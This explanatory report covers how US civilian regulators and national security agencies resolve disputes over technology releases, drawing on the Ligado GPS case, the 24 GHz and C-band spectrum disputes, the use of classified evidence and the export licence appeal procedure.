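# Resolving disputes between civilian regulators and national security agencies over technology release

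## Who decides on a release and what an objection can do

When a government controls a technology, a civilian regulator usually decides whether to release it. This is a non-military public body that decides, or advises on, whether anyone may sell, use, export or publish the technology. Security agencies (defence, intelligence and homeland security bodies) seldom hold that power, but they can object, which means formally asking the regulator to refuse, delay or limit the release.

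In April 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates all non-federal use of radio spectrum in the United States, voted unanimously to let Ligado Networks deploy a nationwide 5G network. The Department of Defense, other federal agencies and major airlines had all opposed the plan, according to the South China Morning Post's *FCC approves satellite venture Ligado’s 5G network plans despite Pentagon objections*. Ligado's frequencies were in the L-band, which GPS also uses, so the commissioners attached conditions meant to prevent interference with GPS.

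They could do so because they treated the Pentagon's objection as advice. Under other American regimes, an objection on the same evidence could have gone to the president or bound the civilian body. Anyone handling such a dispute needs to know which regime applies before arguing the merits.

### What counts as a release, and what each side protects

A release may be a licence to operate, like Ligado's, or an export, such as the sale of a machine tool to a foreign buyer. It may also be the publication of knowledge or the launch of a product. The form matters because the law requires permission for some releases and not for others. Nobody may transmit on a licensed frequency or ship a controlled item until an official approves. The technology stays where it is while officials argue, so a hold (a temporary stop while they examine a disagreement) has little downside for the security agency. But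 a scientist ordinarily needs no permission to publish, and most companies need none to launch a product, so the objector has to find a legal power to stop the release, or talk the owner out of it, before it happens. An objection after release may come too late, because although the FCC can modify a licence, no agency can recall a paper that people have already read.

The FCC has to make room for new radio services as well as protect existing ones, while the Pentagon runs GPS and is responsible for the forces that navigate by it. In its 2020 letters, the Department of Defense relied on section 2281 of title 10 of the United States Code, which bars the Secretary of Defense from agreeing to another department or agency's proposed restriction on GPS if it would harm the system's military potential. The Pentagon read this to mean that a secretary who expected such harm from Ligado's network had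 to oppose it, and Mark Esper, then the secretary, asked the FCC to refuse the licence. But the statute places that duty on the secretary, and the FCC did not take it as an order to do so.

The Pentagon and the FCC can disagree about a release and each be right under its own mandate. Suppose engineers on both sides agree that a new mobile network poses a small risk to certain military receivers. The Pentagon gains little from taking that risk, since cheaper mobile service is not its business. The FCC has to weigh the risk against the value of the network, and may conclude that the network is worth allowing with a power limit. More testing would not settle the disagreement, because the agencies are weighing the same risk differently.

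Testing can still narrow the factual disputes that often arise as well, as they did in the Ligado case. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department body that manages federal spectrum and presents the executive branch's views to the FCC, led a technical group on compatibility with GPS. The Department of Defense acknowledged in August 2020 that the group's participants had reached no consensus on the conclusions.

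### Four legal weights

The weakest form of objection is advice, which the regulator may reject. In December 2019, NTIA told the FCC on behalf of the executive branch that it could not recommend approving Ligado's applications (NTIA, 2020). The FCC approved them four months later.

An objection carries somewhat more weight when the security agency can appeal the decision to higher officials. The Pentagon, for example, can take a case to more senior committees, and finally to the president, if it disagrees with a decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department body that issues export licences.

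A security agency may share the decision with other agencies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, made up of several departments and chaired by the Treasury, reviews certain foreign investments in American businesses. If its members cannot agree, the case goes to the president.

The strongest type of objection is binding on the civilian body. If the head of a defence agency determines that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order the applicant to keep it secret.

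The weight an objection carries determines where each side should focus its effort. An agency that can only advise has to persuade, so its success depends almost entirely on its evidence and on how early it raises its objection. An agency that can appeal must also decide whether the case is worth its senior officials' time. Members of a joint body have to bargain, mostly over conditions, which are binding limits that a regulator attaches to an approval to meet an objection. When the agency's determination is binding, the civilian body has no discretion, and any check on a mistaken objection has to come from elsewhere, such as a court or Congress.

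An agency whose objection is legally only advice may have political allies who can reach the president. In the week before the Ligado decision, Jim Inhofe, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed, its top Democrat, asked President Trump to bar the company from moving forward, the South China Morning Post reported. Whether the president can act on such a request depends on what kind of body the regulator is.

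### How far a president can direct each kind of regulator

An executive department such as Commerce has a single head, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss at any time. NTIA and BIS both sit inside Commerce. A quarrel between BIS and the Pentagon is therefore a quarrel between two subordinates of the same person, who can end it. (Lawyers have long argued over whether a president may personally take a decision that a statute assigns to a named official, or may only fire the official and find another. A secretary who wants to stay in office has little reason to test the point.)

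An independent commission has several members, usually from both parties, who serve fixed terms. Congress designed these commissions to be somewhat independent of the White House. For many of them, it let the president remove a member only "for cause", usually defined as inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Presidents influenced them largely through appointments.

On 18 February 2025, Trump sought to bring independent agencies under closer White House control through Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). These agencies must now submit significant regulatory actions to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publishing them. Their chairmen must regularly consult the White House's budget office and its domestic and economic policy councils. The budget office may also block the agencies' spending on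 particular activities, so far as the law allows.

The clause on legal interpretation is probably the most important one for a disputed release. It bars executive branch employees from advancing, as the position of the United States, a reading of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's, unless one of them authorises it. A president could try to use the clause to decide for the FCC's lawyers whether a statute like the GPS provision restricts the commission.

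The order is narrower than its title suggests. Its regulatory review covers rulemaking, so a decision on a single licence would ordinarily fall outside it. The offices that chairmen must consult do not include the National Security Council. The order also preserves the authority that statutes give to an agency or its head, so whoever Congress authorised to grant a licence keeps that power.

The courts made the larger change. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without citing any of the statute's grounds for removal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), held the commissioners' protection from removal unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that supported it. The six-justice majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be free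 to remove those who exercise it for him. In their view, the FTC exercises that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court.

The ruling decides only the FTC's case, but dozens of other commissions have similar clauses. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the president can now likely remove their members at will. The Federal Reserve is the clear exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*.

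The FCC's statute gives commissioners no for-cause protection, so the ruling mainly affects the argument that Congress implied this protection without writing it down. A dismissed commissioner could once have made that argument, but it now looks very weak because the FCC issues binding rules and enforces them against private companies. *What does it mean if the FCC isn't independent?* (Dillon, 2025) recounts how the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, pointed to the lack of protection in December 2025 when he told senators that the agency was not formally independent. Within minutes, the FCC had removed the word "independent" from its website, according to TheWrap's *FCC Updates Website in Real-Time to Reflect Brendan Carr's Testimony*.

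Even so, a president who can fire commissioners cannot decide a licence himself. If he wants the FCC to refuse one and its commissioners will not, he can dismiss them, but he then needs successors, whom the Senate must confirm. The Communications Act sets the quorum at three. The FCC had only three members when Carr testified, so dismissing even one then would have stopped it from voting. Courts can also still review the final decision, meaning the one that takes legal effect unless a court, the legislature or the president undoes it.

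The Congressional Research Service listed quorum and supermajority requirements among Congress's remaining options, and noted that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules Congress sets for agencies. For technology disputes, this power over procedure probably matters more than the loss of tenure protection. Congress can likely no longer shield a regulator like the FCC from the president, but on this reading it can still prescribe how the regulator must receive an objection, what evidence must be on file, and the deadlines for everyone involved.

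### The default route: the National Security Council

Export licensing and foreign investment review have their own rules and deadlines for escalation, which means passing an unresolved disagreement to more senior officials. Many other disputes have no such rules and go by default to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for coordinating departments on security policy. The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), issued on Trump's first day back in office, lays out the NSC's committees.

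Work starts in a policy coordination committee, where officials of roughly assistant secretary rank prepare options under a chair from the NSC staff. The Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, checks that analysis and decides some matters itself. The next level up is the cabinet-level Principals Committee, chaired by the National Security Advisor. The principals act by consensus, meaning that every voting member present either supports the same option or formally abstains, and the minutes record each vote. If they don't reach consensus and at least one voting member formally refuses to concur, the issue goes to the NSC itself, where the president presides. The principals also vote separately on whether a matter needs the president's attention, and one dissent on that question is enough to send it to the president.

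On paper, only the president can overrule a department that keeps objecting, even if every other department disagrees with it. But a civilian regulator may have difficulty getting a vote. The Secretary of Defense is a member by statute. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses NTIA, BIS and the government's AI testing unit, is not on the list of members, and neither is the chairman of any independent commission. The National Security Advisor controls attendance and can invite them but doesn't have to. Other people may therefore present a regulator's case at a meeting where the objector has a vote. The heads of the intelligence community and the CIA attend only as non-voting advisers. The memorandum sets fixed time limits only for complaints about the minutes, not for settling the substance of a dispute.

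A presidential decision at the end of this route settles the matter for departments. An independent commission still has to hold its own vote, though the threat of dismissal may now put added pressure on its members.

It is unclear how closely practice follows the memorandum. In May 2025 more than 100 NSC officials went on administrative leave in a reorganisation under Marco Rubio, then both Secretary of State and interim National Security Advisor, according to TRT World's *White House said to be revamping National Security Council under Rubio's lead*, which relays the Associated Press and CNN. By June 2026 the staff had shrunk from about 200 to less than half that, and former officials said a small circle had made decisions on Iran without a structured process, according to Ynetnews' *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown*, which relays CNN. The White House rejected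 the claims. These reports are second-hand and concern a war rather than a licence. Still, a regulator cannot safely assume that a disputed release will pass through every committee in the formal process.

### What a memorandum of understanding can bind

Agencies that often disagree tend to write down their own procedure, usually in a memorandum of understanding. This is a signed agreement between public bodies that courts rarely enforce. The FCC and NTIA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which NTIA (2022) dates to 2 August 2022, is a good example.

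The 2022 memorandum of understanding between the FCC and NTIA commits the heads of the two agencies to meet at least quarterly, though the statute requires only two meetings a year, and their staffs to meet monthly. The FCC will "endeavor" to warn NTIA of any proposed action that could interfere with federal operations, if possible at least 20 business days before the action becomes final. Each agency is to support its comments with technical data. If NTIA's spectrum chief and the FCC's chief engineer cannot resolve a concern about interference that is well supported by evidence, they may refer it to the two agency heads for consideration before final action.

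The escalation process ends there. Final action by the FCC "does not require approval of the NTIA", and final action by the NTIA does not require the FCC's approval. Either agency can leave the agreement on 60 days' written notice. The Pentagon did not sign the agreement, although its systems are often the ones at stake.

A memorandum can set out who contacts whom, how early, and with what data, but it cannot move a power that a statute has placed elsewhere or bind anyone outside the agreement. The Ligado dispute showed the limits of the 2003 memorandum. Ligado (2020) argued that the FCC had consulted NTIA for years and given six months' notice of its decision, and that the law required no more. NTIA replied that, notwithstanding the memorandum's basic procedural provisions, the FCC had promised in 2005 to coordinate on changes of this sort, "not merely 'consult'". NTIA was thus relying on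 a duty from outside the memorandum. An agency that wants more than a chance to be heard needs a statute, a presidential order, or at least a commitment in the regulator's own rules.

### The questions in order

A regulator that receives an objection has six questions to answer. The order matters, because each answer narrows the next.

1. Whose decision is it? The regulator should find the statute or order that assigns the final decision and see what weight it gives the objection. If the security agency's determination binds, most of the remaining questions fall away.
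2. What is the objection? The agency may want a refusal, a delay or a limit, and someone with authority has to ask for it. Esper asked for a denial in his own name as secretary, which is a different thing from a worried email out of a laboratory.
3. Is it supported? This covers the evidence and also the reasoning from the evidence to the harm, some of which may be classified.
4. Can conditions meet it? The FCC believed that its conditions protected GPS. NTIA had already told it that Ligado's own offers to reduce the harm were costly and impractical. Conditions that the objector considers unworkable leave the dispute where it was.
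5. Who breaks a deadlock? There should be a named person or committee, with a date. Without one the dispute goes to the NSC, or simply waits, and waiting favours whichever side gains from the way things stand.
6. What follows? The regulator has to give its reasons, check that the conditions hold, and expect the loser to come back. A month after the FCC approved Ligado's network, NTIA petitioned it to rescind the grant or change the conditions, and to suspend the approval in the meantime.

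## Receiving an objection and testing its evidence

To be useful to a regulator, an objection should arrive before the decision, in a single version from all the agencies objecting, with evidence the regulator's engineers can check. Radio spectrum best shows how officials try to manage this, because American agencies constantly comment on one another's spectrum plans and have permanent procedures for doing so. Most of this coordination ends without a public dispute, and the exceptions are well documented.

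### From an agency's engineers to the FCC

The main channel is the Interdepartment Radio Advisory Committee (IRAC), which NTIA chairs and whose members, 19 federal agencies that use spectrum, advise NTIA. *Spectrum Management* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the process. The FCC, which is only a liaison to the committee, sends NTIA a draft of what it plans to do, and NTIA circulates the draft to the members. Each member passes it to the people who run its radios, radars or satellites. At NASA, for example, every relevant centre has its own spectrum manager, and the agency's representative merges their comments into one reply. NTIA considers the members' replies when forming the view it gives the FCC. The FCC then weighs that view alongside any studies that companies and others have filed.

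Because NTIA speaks for the executive branch, the FCC doesn't have to choose between, say, the Navy and the Department of Transportation. But NTIA can soften an objection or fail to pass it on. The committee's members are supposed to make NTIA's job easier by looking beyond their own agencies. According to NTIA's *Interdepartment Radio Advisory Committee (IRAC)* (2026), their basic role in committee is to act in the interest of the United States as a whole.

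The 2022 memorandum between the FCC and NTIA sets a target of 20 business days' notice, which gives the agencies four weeks, though the two agencies' engineering chiefs can agree on a different period. Four weeks is enough time to comment on a draft but far too little for a new interference study. But officials at NASA and at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs weather satellites, told GAO that receiving a draft is what prompts them to consider whether to do a study at all. To compensate, the memorandum calls for both sides to identify, as early as possible, technical issues likely to cause a dispute.

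The FCC and NTIA agreed to "endeavor" to support their contributions with technical data, including test results and receiver performance "where appropriate", but nothing in the text makes an objection without data inadmissible. Evidence matters more if the dispute goes up to the agency heads. That route is meant for "evidence-based concerns", so an agency without evidence has a weak case for using it.

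The two agencies also promised to reassess the memorandum within four years of when it took effect, so the first reassessment was due by 2 August 2026. Neither appears to have announced one by early October.

### The 24 GHz dispute

In October 2014 the FCC began asking whether mobile networks could use several high-frequency bands, including one at 24 GHz. Weather satellites use a neighbouring band to detect faint natural signals that reveal water vapour in the atmosphere. Those signals have a fixed frequency, so the satellites cannot move to another band. Mobile transmitters leak a little energy outside their own band, and a small leak can be worse than a large one because it may produce a wrong reading that is plausible enough to go into a forecast.

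The question was how much leakage to allow. The FCC proposed its standard limit, equivalent to −20 decibel-watts per 200 megahertz. (A limit 10 decibels lower allows a tenth of the power.) The FCC sought comment in 2014 and 2015, set the general rules in July 2016, and opened the 24 GHz band to mobile service in November 2017.

NASA first commented on the 24 GHz band in response to a draft of the November 2017 decision. It said that studies for the 2019 World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments update the international rules on spectrum, were still at an early stage, and suggested that the FCC commit to changing the limit later if the studies showed a need. The request was sensible given how early the studies were, but it came three years into the proceeding. NOAA first commented on a draft of a June 2018 order, after the FCC had already allocated the band.

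NOAA officials told GAO that nothing in the 2014 notice suggested their instruments were at risk. GAO pointed out that the notice included explicit questions about both leakage limits and the 24 GHz band. NOAA had a better excuse for the later years, when it was working on the international studies and assumed that American rules would follow their outcome. The FCC didn't wait for that outcome, and later cited the two agencies' silence as a reason to support its existing limit internationally.

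The agencies then stopped agreeing on the studies as well. NOAA prepared five between spring 2017 and summer 2018, one for each international technical meeting. The United States sent the first four by consensus, but by the fourth the FCC was disputing NOAA's methods. The agencies had to present both sets of results, with NOAA's in square brackets to mark them as provisional. They could not agree on the fifth, so the United States sent no final study to the last technical meeting.

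In November 2018 officials met representatives of the wireless industry to try again. The FCC and the companies asked to see the intermediate steps of NOAA's calculation. The request was fair, because a reviewer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot find an error in between. NOAA's commercial software could not produce the intermediate steps, so NOAA and NASA ran a new study on NASA's own software and presented it to the FCC in March 2019. The FCC objected to the study's assumptions about how companies would deploy 5G and about the satellite sensors. NOAA and NASA replied that they had followed guidance from international expert groups in which the FCC had taken part. The meetings ended in May without a resolution, around the time the FCC finished auctioning the band.

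Officials at several agencies could not tell GAO who had made the final decision on the U.S. position. Shortly before a key international meeting, the FCC had asked the Executive Office of the President to support its preferred limit. Some officials at other agencies considered this request outside the normal process. The United States backed the FCC's limit in the last rounds of negotiations, although earlier U.S. studies had pointed to a much stricter one.

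The 2019 conference adopted a leakage limit of −33 decibel-watts per 200 megahertz for base stations, tightening to −39 from September 2027. The initial limit allows about a twentieth of the leakage that the FCC's rule did, and the later one about an eightieth. Others clearly shared the objectors' view that the old limit was too loose, and in April 2021 the FCC asked for comment on bringing its rules into line. But a negotiated limit doesn't prove that NOAA's model was right, and FCC officials had reason to say that countries may base their positions on more than technical studies.

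The committee handled two other bands in the same proceeding with much less trouble. NTIA concluded in 2016 that the FCC's proposed limit would protect satellites near 37 GHz, and NASA agreed. At 32 GHz, studies led by the Department of Defense found that mobile networks could not share the band with radars, and the wireless industry lost interest. In both cases one analysis convinced the key parties, so nobody had to choose between competing analyses. The process had no way to proceed when no single analysis convinced them.

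### What GAO asked for, and what changed

GAO traced much of the trouble to the agencies having no agreed way to make a decision when they could not reach consensus, and no agreed procedure for designing an interference study. On the lack of a decision process, FCC officials told GAO that a formal route for escalation might be useful, but also that more clarity might be unnecessary because the FCC and NTIA have separate jurisdictions.

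GAO made 11 recommendations in *Spectrum Management* (2021), most of them in matching pairs for the FCC and NTIA. In mid-2026, the report's status page showed seven closed and four open.

| What GAO recommended | To whom | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A process for deciding without consensus | FCC, NTIA | Closed |
| Shared goals and a way to track them | FCC, NTIA | Closed |
| An updated memorandum of understanding | FCC, NTIA | Closed |
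| A review of the guidance for preparing international positions | FCC, NTIA | Open, partly addressed |
| Procedures for designing interference studies | FCC, NTIA | Open |
| Written procedures for raising interference concerns | NOAA | Closed |

The closures deserve some scepticism. GAO closed the recommendations on the memorandum partly because the new text promised regular reassessments, but the first was not due for more than three years. It closed the recommendations on how to decide without consensus largely because President Biden had created the Interagency Spectrum Advisory Council by presidential memorandum in November 2023.

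NTIA's *Charter of the Interagency Spectrum Advisory Council* sets out the steps for resolving a disagreement between NTIA and another agency. NTIA may first ask the council, whose members are at assistant secretary level or equivalent, to meet and seek a solution. If that fails, NTIA must ask the Secretary of Commerce and the head of the objecting agency to help find one. After that, either NTIA or a member agency may refer the matter to the national security process for a final decision. This is an improvement on 2019 because an agency can now take its case beyond NTIA without using informal channels.

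However, the charter sets no deadlines for any of these steps. It also covers only disagreements between NTIA and other agencies. The FCC is a member of the council, but the charter leaves every member's legal authority intact, so the council can settle the executive branch's position without binding the FCC. In the 24 GHz dispute, NTIA, NOAA and NASA were already on the same side, and their disagreement was with the FCC.

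It is hard to tell from outside whether the council still operates. Its charter has no end date and requires at least four meetings a year, and there is no public sign that NTIA has terminated it. Yet the White House's *Winning the 6G Race*, a presidential memorandum of December 2025, does not mention the council, even though it orders the kind of work the council was meant to oversee. Under the memorandum, NTIA must study moving federal systems out of the frequencies between 7.125 and 7.4 GHz and report within 12 months through three presidential assistants. NTIA must also show that the move will not materially impair the security missions that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence identify in the band. This puts the burden of proof on the civilian agency, whereas in an ordinary FCC proceeding the objector has to make the case.

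In January 2021, an outside committee of spectrum experts recommended that the FCC and NTIA adopt fixed timeframes and an escalation process for difficult cases. The Commerce Department did not renew the committee, which ended on 30 September 2025, according to NTIA's *CSMAC* page.

The open recommendations on study design probably matter more than the closed ones. NTIA told GAO in 2024 that work under the National Spectrum Strategy would address the problem. GAO asked both agencies for updates in February and March 2026 and had no answers when it last updated the page. The next conference is due in 2027, and the FCC was already collecting comments on draft American positions by February 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *Wireless Roundup (March 2026)* (2026). The agencies could therefore repeat the 2018 argument over a different band.

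They may also have less time for it. *Trump Admin Pulls Back Obama-Era Spectrum Policy* (Dreid, September 2026) reported that the White House was withdrawing guidance that, in its view, made federal spectrum harder to repurpose. *FCC Interested in 1.6 GHz Auction in 2028, NTIA Official Says* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) described a White House budget office memo aimed at speeding up government spectrum reviews. Faster reviews are not necessarily worse, but they leave less time for an agency that starts its study only when the draft arrives.

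### An objection after the sale: 5G and aircraft altimeters

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground, and pilots rely on it most when landing in poor visibility. Altimeters operate between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz. In February 2020 the FCC opened 3.7 to 3.98 GHz, part of the C-band, to 5G. It reasoned that power limits and a 220-megahertz gap between the bands would protect altimeters. The aviation industry worried that many older altimeters pick up strong signals from well outside their band. If so, 5G transmitters could disturb them even without leaking any signal into the altimeter band.

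In October 2020 RTCA, which develops technical standards for aviation, published a study predicting harmful interference. On 1 December the Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote to NTIA asking for a postponement of the auction, which was due to start a week later. NTIA did not put the letter on the FCC's record. The auction went ahead and raised about $81 billion.

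The FAA is a safety regulator, not a security agency, but it was in the same position as any agency whose objection does not arrive in time to affect the decision. It had no power over the licences, for which companies had paid enormous sums, but it did have power over aircraft. In November 2021 it warned operators about possible interference, and AT&T and Verizon agreed to postpone their 5G launch from 5 December to 5 January. On 7 December the FAA issued directives that would bar landings dependent on altimeters wherever it found a risk from 5G. With airlines facing mass cancellations, the two companies first refused a further delay and then accepted one, to 19 January. The day before the launch, they agreed to leave some transmitters near airports switched off, but several foreign airlines still cancelled flights.

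Once the FAA had detailed data on the transmitters' locations and power, it tested particular altimeter models against actual conditions at particular airports. By 16 January it had cleared an estimated 45% of the American commercial fleet for low-visibility landings at many affected airports, and by the end of the month about 90%. This suggests that much of the danger in the earlier analysis came from not knowing which altimeters would meet which signals. It doesn't show that the FAA was wrong to worry, since the companies were limiting transmissions near airports at the time and some altimeters did need to be replaced or fitted with filters.

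The longer-term fix took two more years. In June 2022 the companies agreed to keep some of their limits until July 2023 while airlines fitted filters or new altimeters. In May 2023 the FAA required airliners to have altimeters that could tolerate the 5G signals by February 2024. The companies agreed to these delays voluntarily, without an FCC order, because the FAA could otherwise have grounded flights. Most security agencies have no comparable power and could not count on the same result.

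The formal challenges moved even more slowly. Petitions against the FCC's 2020 order, some filed that May, were still pending in April 2026, when the FCC asked for new comments on technical points, including the altimeters, according to Wiley Rein's *Wireless Roundup (May 2026)* (2026).

The FCC and the FAA have since followed a better order for the next part of the band, between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz. The FAA proposed new performance standards for altimeters in January 2026, before the FCC had settled its rules. In July the FCC made 160 megahertz available for auction and resolved a number of the old petitions. National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026) reported that new service is to begin in December 2030, after a first round of altimeter replacements. The FCC has also planned rebates for aircraft operators that upgrade early, and in October it asked for comment on the amounts, according to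 Legal 500's *Wireless Roundup (November 2026)* (2026). In 2020 the aviation industry had a strong reason to resist, because it faced the cost of a change that benefited someone else. Rebates weaken that incentive, and because the launch date is tied to the replacements, the industry no longer has to ask for more time.

### Evidence that the other side may not see

The weather satellite and altimeter disputes depended mainly on scientific and commercial data. A security agency may instead rely on intelligence or on a weapon's weaknesses, and say that it cannot show its evidence. There are three common ways to test such evidence anyway.

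The simplest way for a regulator to test secret evidence is to have cleared staff. Besides a security clearance, they need the agency that holds the information to accept that they need to know it. The staff who get access should include someone able to check the analysis. If a chairman receives a secret briefing and the engineers do not, the regulator has heard the conclusion without testing it. The same problem arises if the standard itself is secret, as it is for frontier AI models under Executive Order 14409.

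The second method is an unclassified summary, which leaves out sources and methods but gives the affected company the substance of the allegation. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had violated a charity's right to due process, partly by using classified evidence without trying to reduce the disadvantage to the charity. The court suggested providing an unclassified summary or giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance. A usable summary in a technology case would state the harm the agency expects and how the release would cause it, because a company cannot answer a general claim that "disclosure would damage national security."

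Lastly, a judge may read the classified record in private, without the company or its lawyers. Congress added this procedure to the foreign investment review law in 2018. If classified material is necessary to resolve a challenge, the court receives it from the government alone and keeps it under seal. The judge can check that the evidence exists and supports the decision. But nobody present has both the knowledge and the motive to dispute it, and a judge is unlikely to notice a bad assumption in an engineering model without help.

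The leading case on what evidence the government must show a company is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in July 2014. In 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and around restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. It notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) only after completing the purchase. The committee restricted work on the sites, and that September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Neither gave the company any of the evidence behind the decision.

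The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure. Ralls had acquired property, and the government could not take it away without due process. At a minimum, the company was entitled to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence. The court did not require the government to disclose classified material or consider whether the wind farms were a threat. The two sides settled in 2015.

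*Ralls* may not help a company in a dispute over a new release, because the ruling depended on property that Ralls already owned. A firm still waiting for a licence may have no such interest, and would then have to look for rights in the licensing statute or general administrative law. Still, the ruling gives regulators a sensible minimum whether or not the Constitution requires it, because a company that sees the unclassified evidence can correct mistakes about its own product, which it usually knows better than the agencies do.

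Security agencies often argue that others should defer to them because they have seen secret intelligence that others have not, and because a mistake about a threat may do irreversible damage. Courts accept much of this argument. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court gave substantial weight to the government's judgment about the risk of Chinese access to users' data. Yet it upheld the law without considering the classified evidence the government had filed. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not considered it, because the company had been unable to see it.

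Regulators have the most reason to defer to intelligence agencies on what an adversary wants or can do, because the agencies have information that regulators cannot get elsewhere. They have much less reason to defer on what effect a particular release would have. Whether a transmitter at a given power will disturb a given receiver is an engineering question, and the Pentagon is no better than the FCC at answering it just because the receiver is secret. If anything, a regulator with cleared staff should test secret evidence more rigorously than public evidence, because secrecy excludes the outside critics who would usually find errors.

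### Signs that this step is failing

The dates on the file are the easiest thing to check. After the FCC first asked about 24 GHz, NASA took 37 months to comment on the band and NOAA took 44. A late objection can still be sound, because new evidence does turn up, as the RTCA study did eight months after the FCC's order on the C-band. The objector should be able to say what it has learned since the last deadline. If it has learned nothing, the regulator has reason to suspect that the objector wasn't paying attention or hopes to win by delay.

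Another warning sign is a study that combines worst cases without estimating how likely the combination is. If harm requires five independent conditions, and each holds one time in ten, all five will coincide once in 100,000 times. That may be tolerable for a service that can discard an occasional bad reading, but it would be far too often for an airliner, where designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion flight hours. The FAA therefore had good reason to study extremes. But a regulator who receives only the extreme case can't tell whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The regulator should ask for the range of each assumption, how often the bad end of the range occurs, and whether the conditions tend to occur together.

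Rival tests may also measure different things. In the GPS dispute, one side counted a rise in background noise as harm, while the other looked for a loss of performance. More testing of that kind does not settle the dispute. Before anyone tests, the regulator should get both sides to agree in writing on the measure, the threshold and the inputs. Even a written agreement may not hold. The 24 GHz studies used inputs from international groups to which the FCC belonged, but the FCC disputed those inputs once it saw the results. Someone needs the authority to rule on an input when a party changes its mind, and the agencies have not yet agreed on who that is.

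## Escalating a disagreement: the export licence procedure

Agencies still have no agreed way to settle disputes over spectrum, but they have had one for exports since December 1995, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995). Under the order, one official must decide each disputed application, the losing agency can appeal up to three times, and every step below the president has a deadline. The procedure now in use is set out in section 750.4 of the export regulations, in BIS's *Part 750*.

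The procedure covers "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Thermal cameras, machine tools and advanced chips can all qualify, and whether BIS should allow a sale often depends on the buyer.

### The four levels

BIS has nine days from registering an application to decide it, return it or refer it to other agencies. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, but they can tell BIS that they don't need to see certain types. BIS sends its own analysis with the referral.

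Each agency then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. To recommend denial, it must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. The rule treats an agency that fails to do this in time as having no objection, so an official who is uneasy about a sale can't stop it by delaying the agency's response.

If the agencies disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, where officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy discuss it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA have non-voting seats, and the exporter can present information in person. In most cases the committee's chair, a civil servant employed by Commerce, considers the agencies' recommendations and decides alone. The U.S. Code makes three exceptions, letting the committee decide by majority vote on technology for the hottest parts of jet engines, on commercial communications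 satellites, and on "emerging or foundational technology".

An agency that disagrees with the chair can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries from the same four departments decide by majority vote. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, explained in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that the chair's decision stands if the vote is tied. Defense therefore needs three of the four votes to overturn the chair, including both State's and Energy's if Commerce supports its own chair.

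The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the four cabinet secretaries and chaired by the Secretary of Commerce. The board also decides by majority vote, and any department that loses can appeal to the president.

An agency has five days to make each appeal, in writing. If no agency appeals in that time, the decision is final. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign the other two. A Secretary of Defense is unlikely to spend time on a shipment of machine tools unless the staff can explain why it matters, so the signature requirement filters out weak objections without anyone having to rule that they are weak.

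### One application, day by day

Suppose a company wants to sell thermal cameras to a foreign university. State and Energy would approve the sale, but Defense believes the university's laboratory works for that country's army. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the case proceeds as follows.

| Latest day | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | BIS registers the application | |
| 9 | BIS refers it to Defense, State and Energy | 9 days from registration |
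| 39 | Defense recommends denial; State and Energy recommend approval | 30 days from referral |
| 53 | The Operating Committee's chair approves the sale | 14 days from the agencies' deadline |
| 58 | A Senate-confirmed Defense official appeals | 5 days |
| 69 | The Advisory Committee votes three to one for the sale | 11 days from the appeal |
| 74 | The Secretary of Defense appeals | 5 days |
| 85 | The Review Board votes three to one for the sale | 11 days from the appeal |
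| 90 | The Secretary of Defense appeals to the president | 5 days |

The periods add up to 90 days, the order's overall limit. Each period is a maximum, so if the chair decides in two days, every later deadline comes sooner. The periods are counted in calendar days, so if the chair announces a decision on a Thursday, Defense has three working days to brief a Senate-confirmed official and get a signature.

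By day 90, BIS must have resolved the case or the dispute must have reached the president, who has no deadline for deciding. A denial also takes further time to become final. BIS must notify the exporter within five days of deciding to deny the licence, give its specific reasons as far as security allows, and describe any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS announces that it has changed its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the exporter then has another 45 days to appeal.

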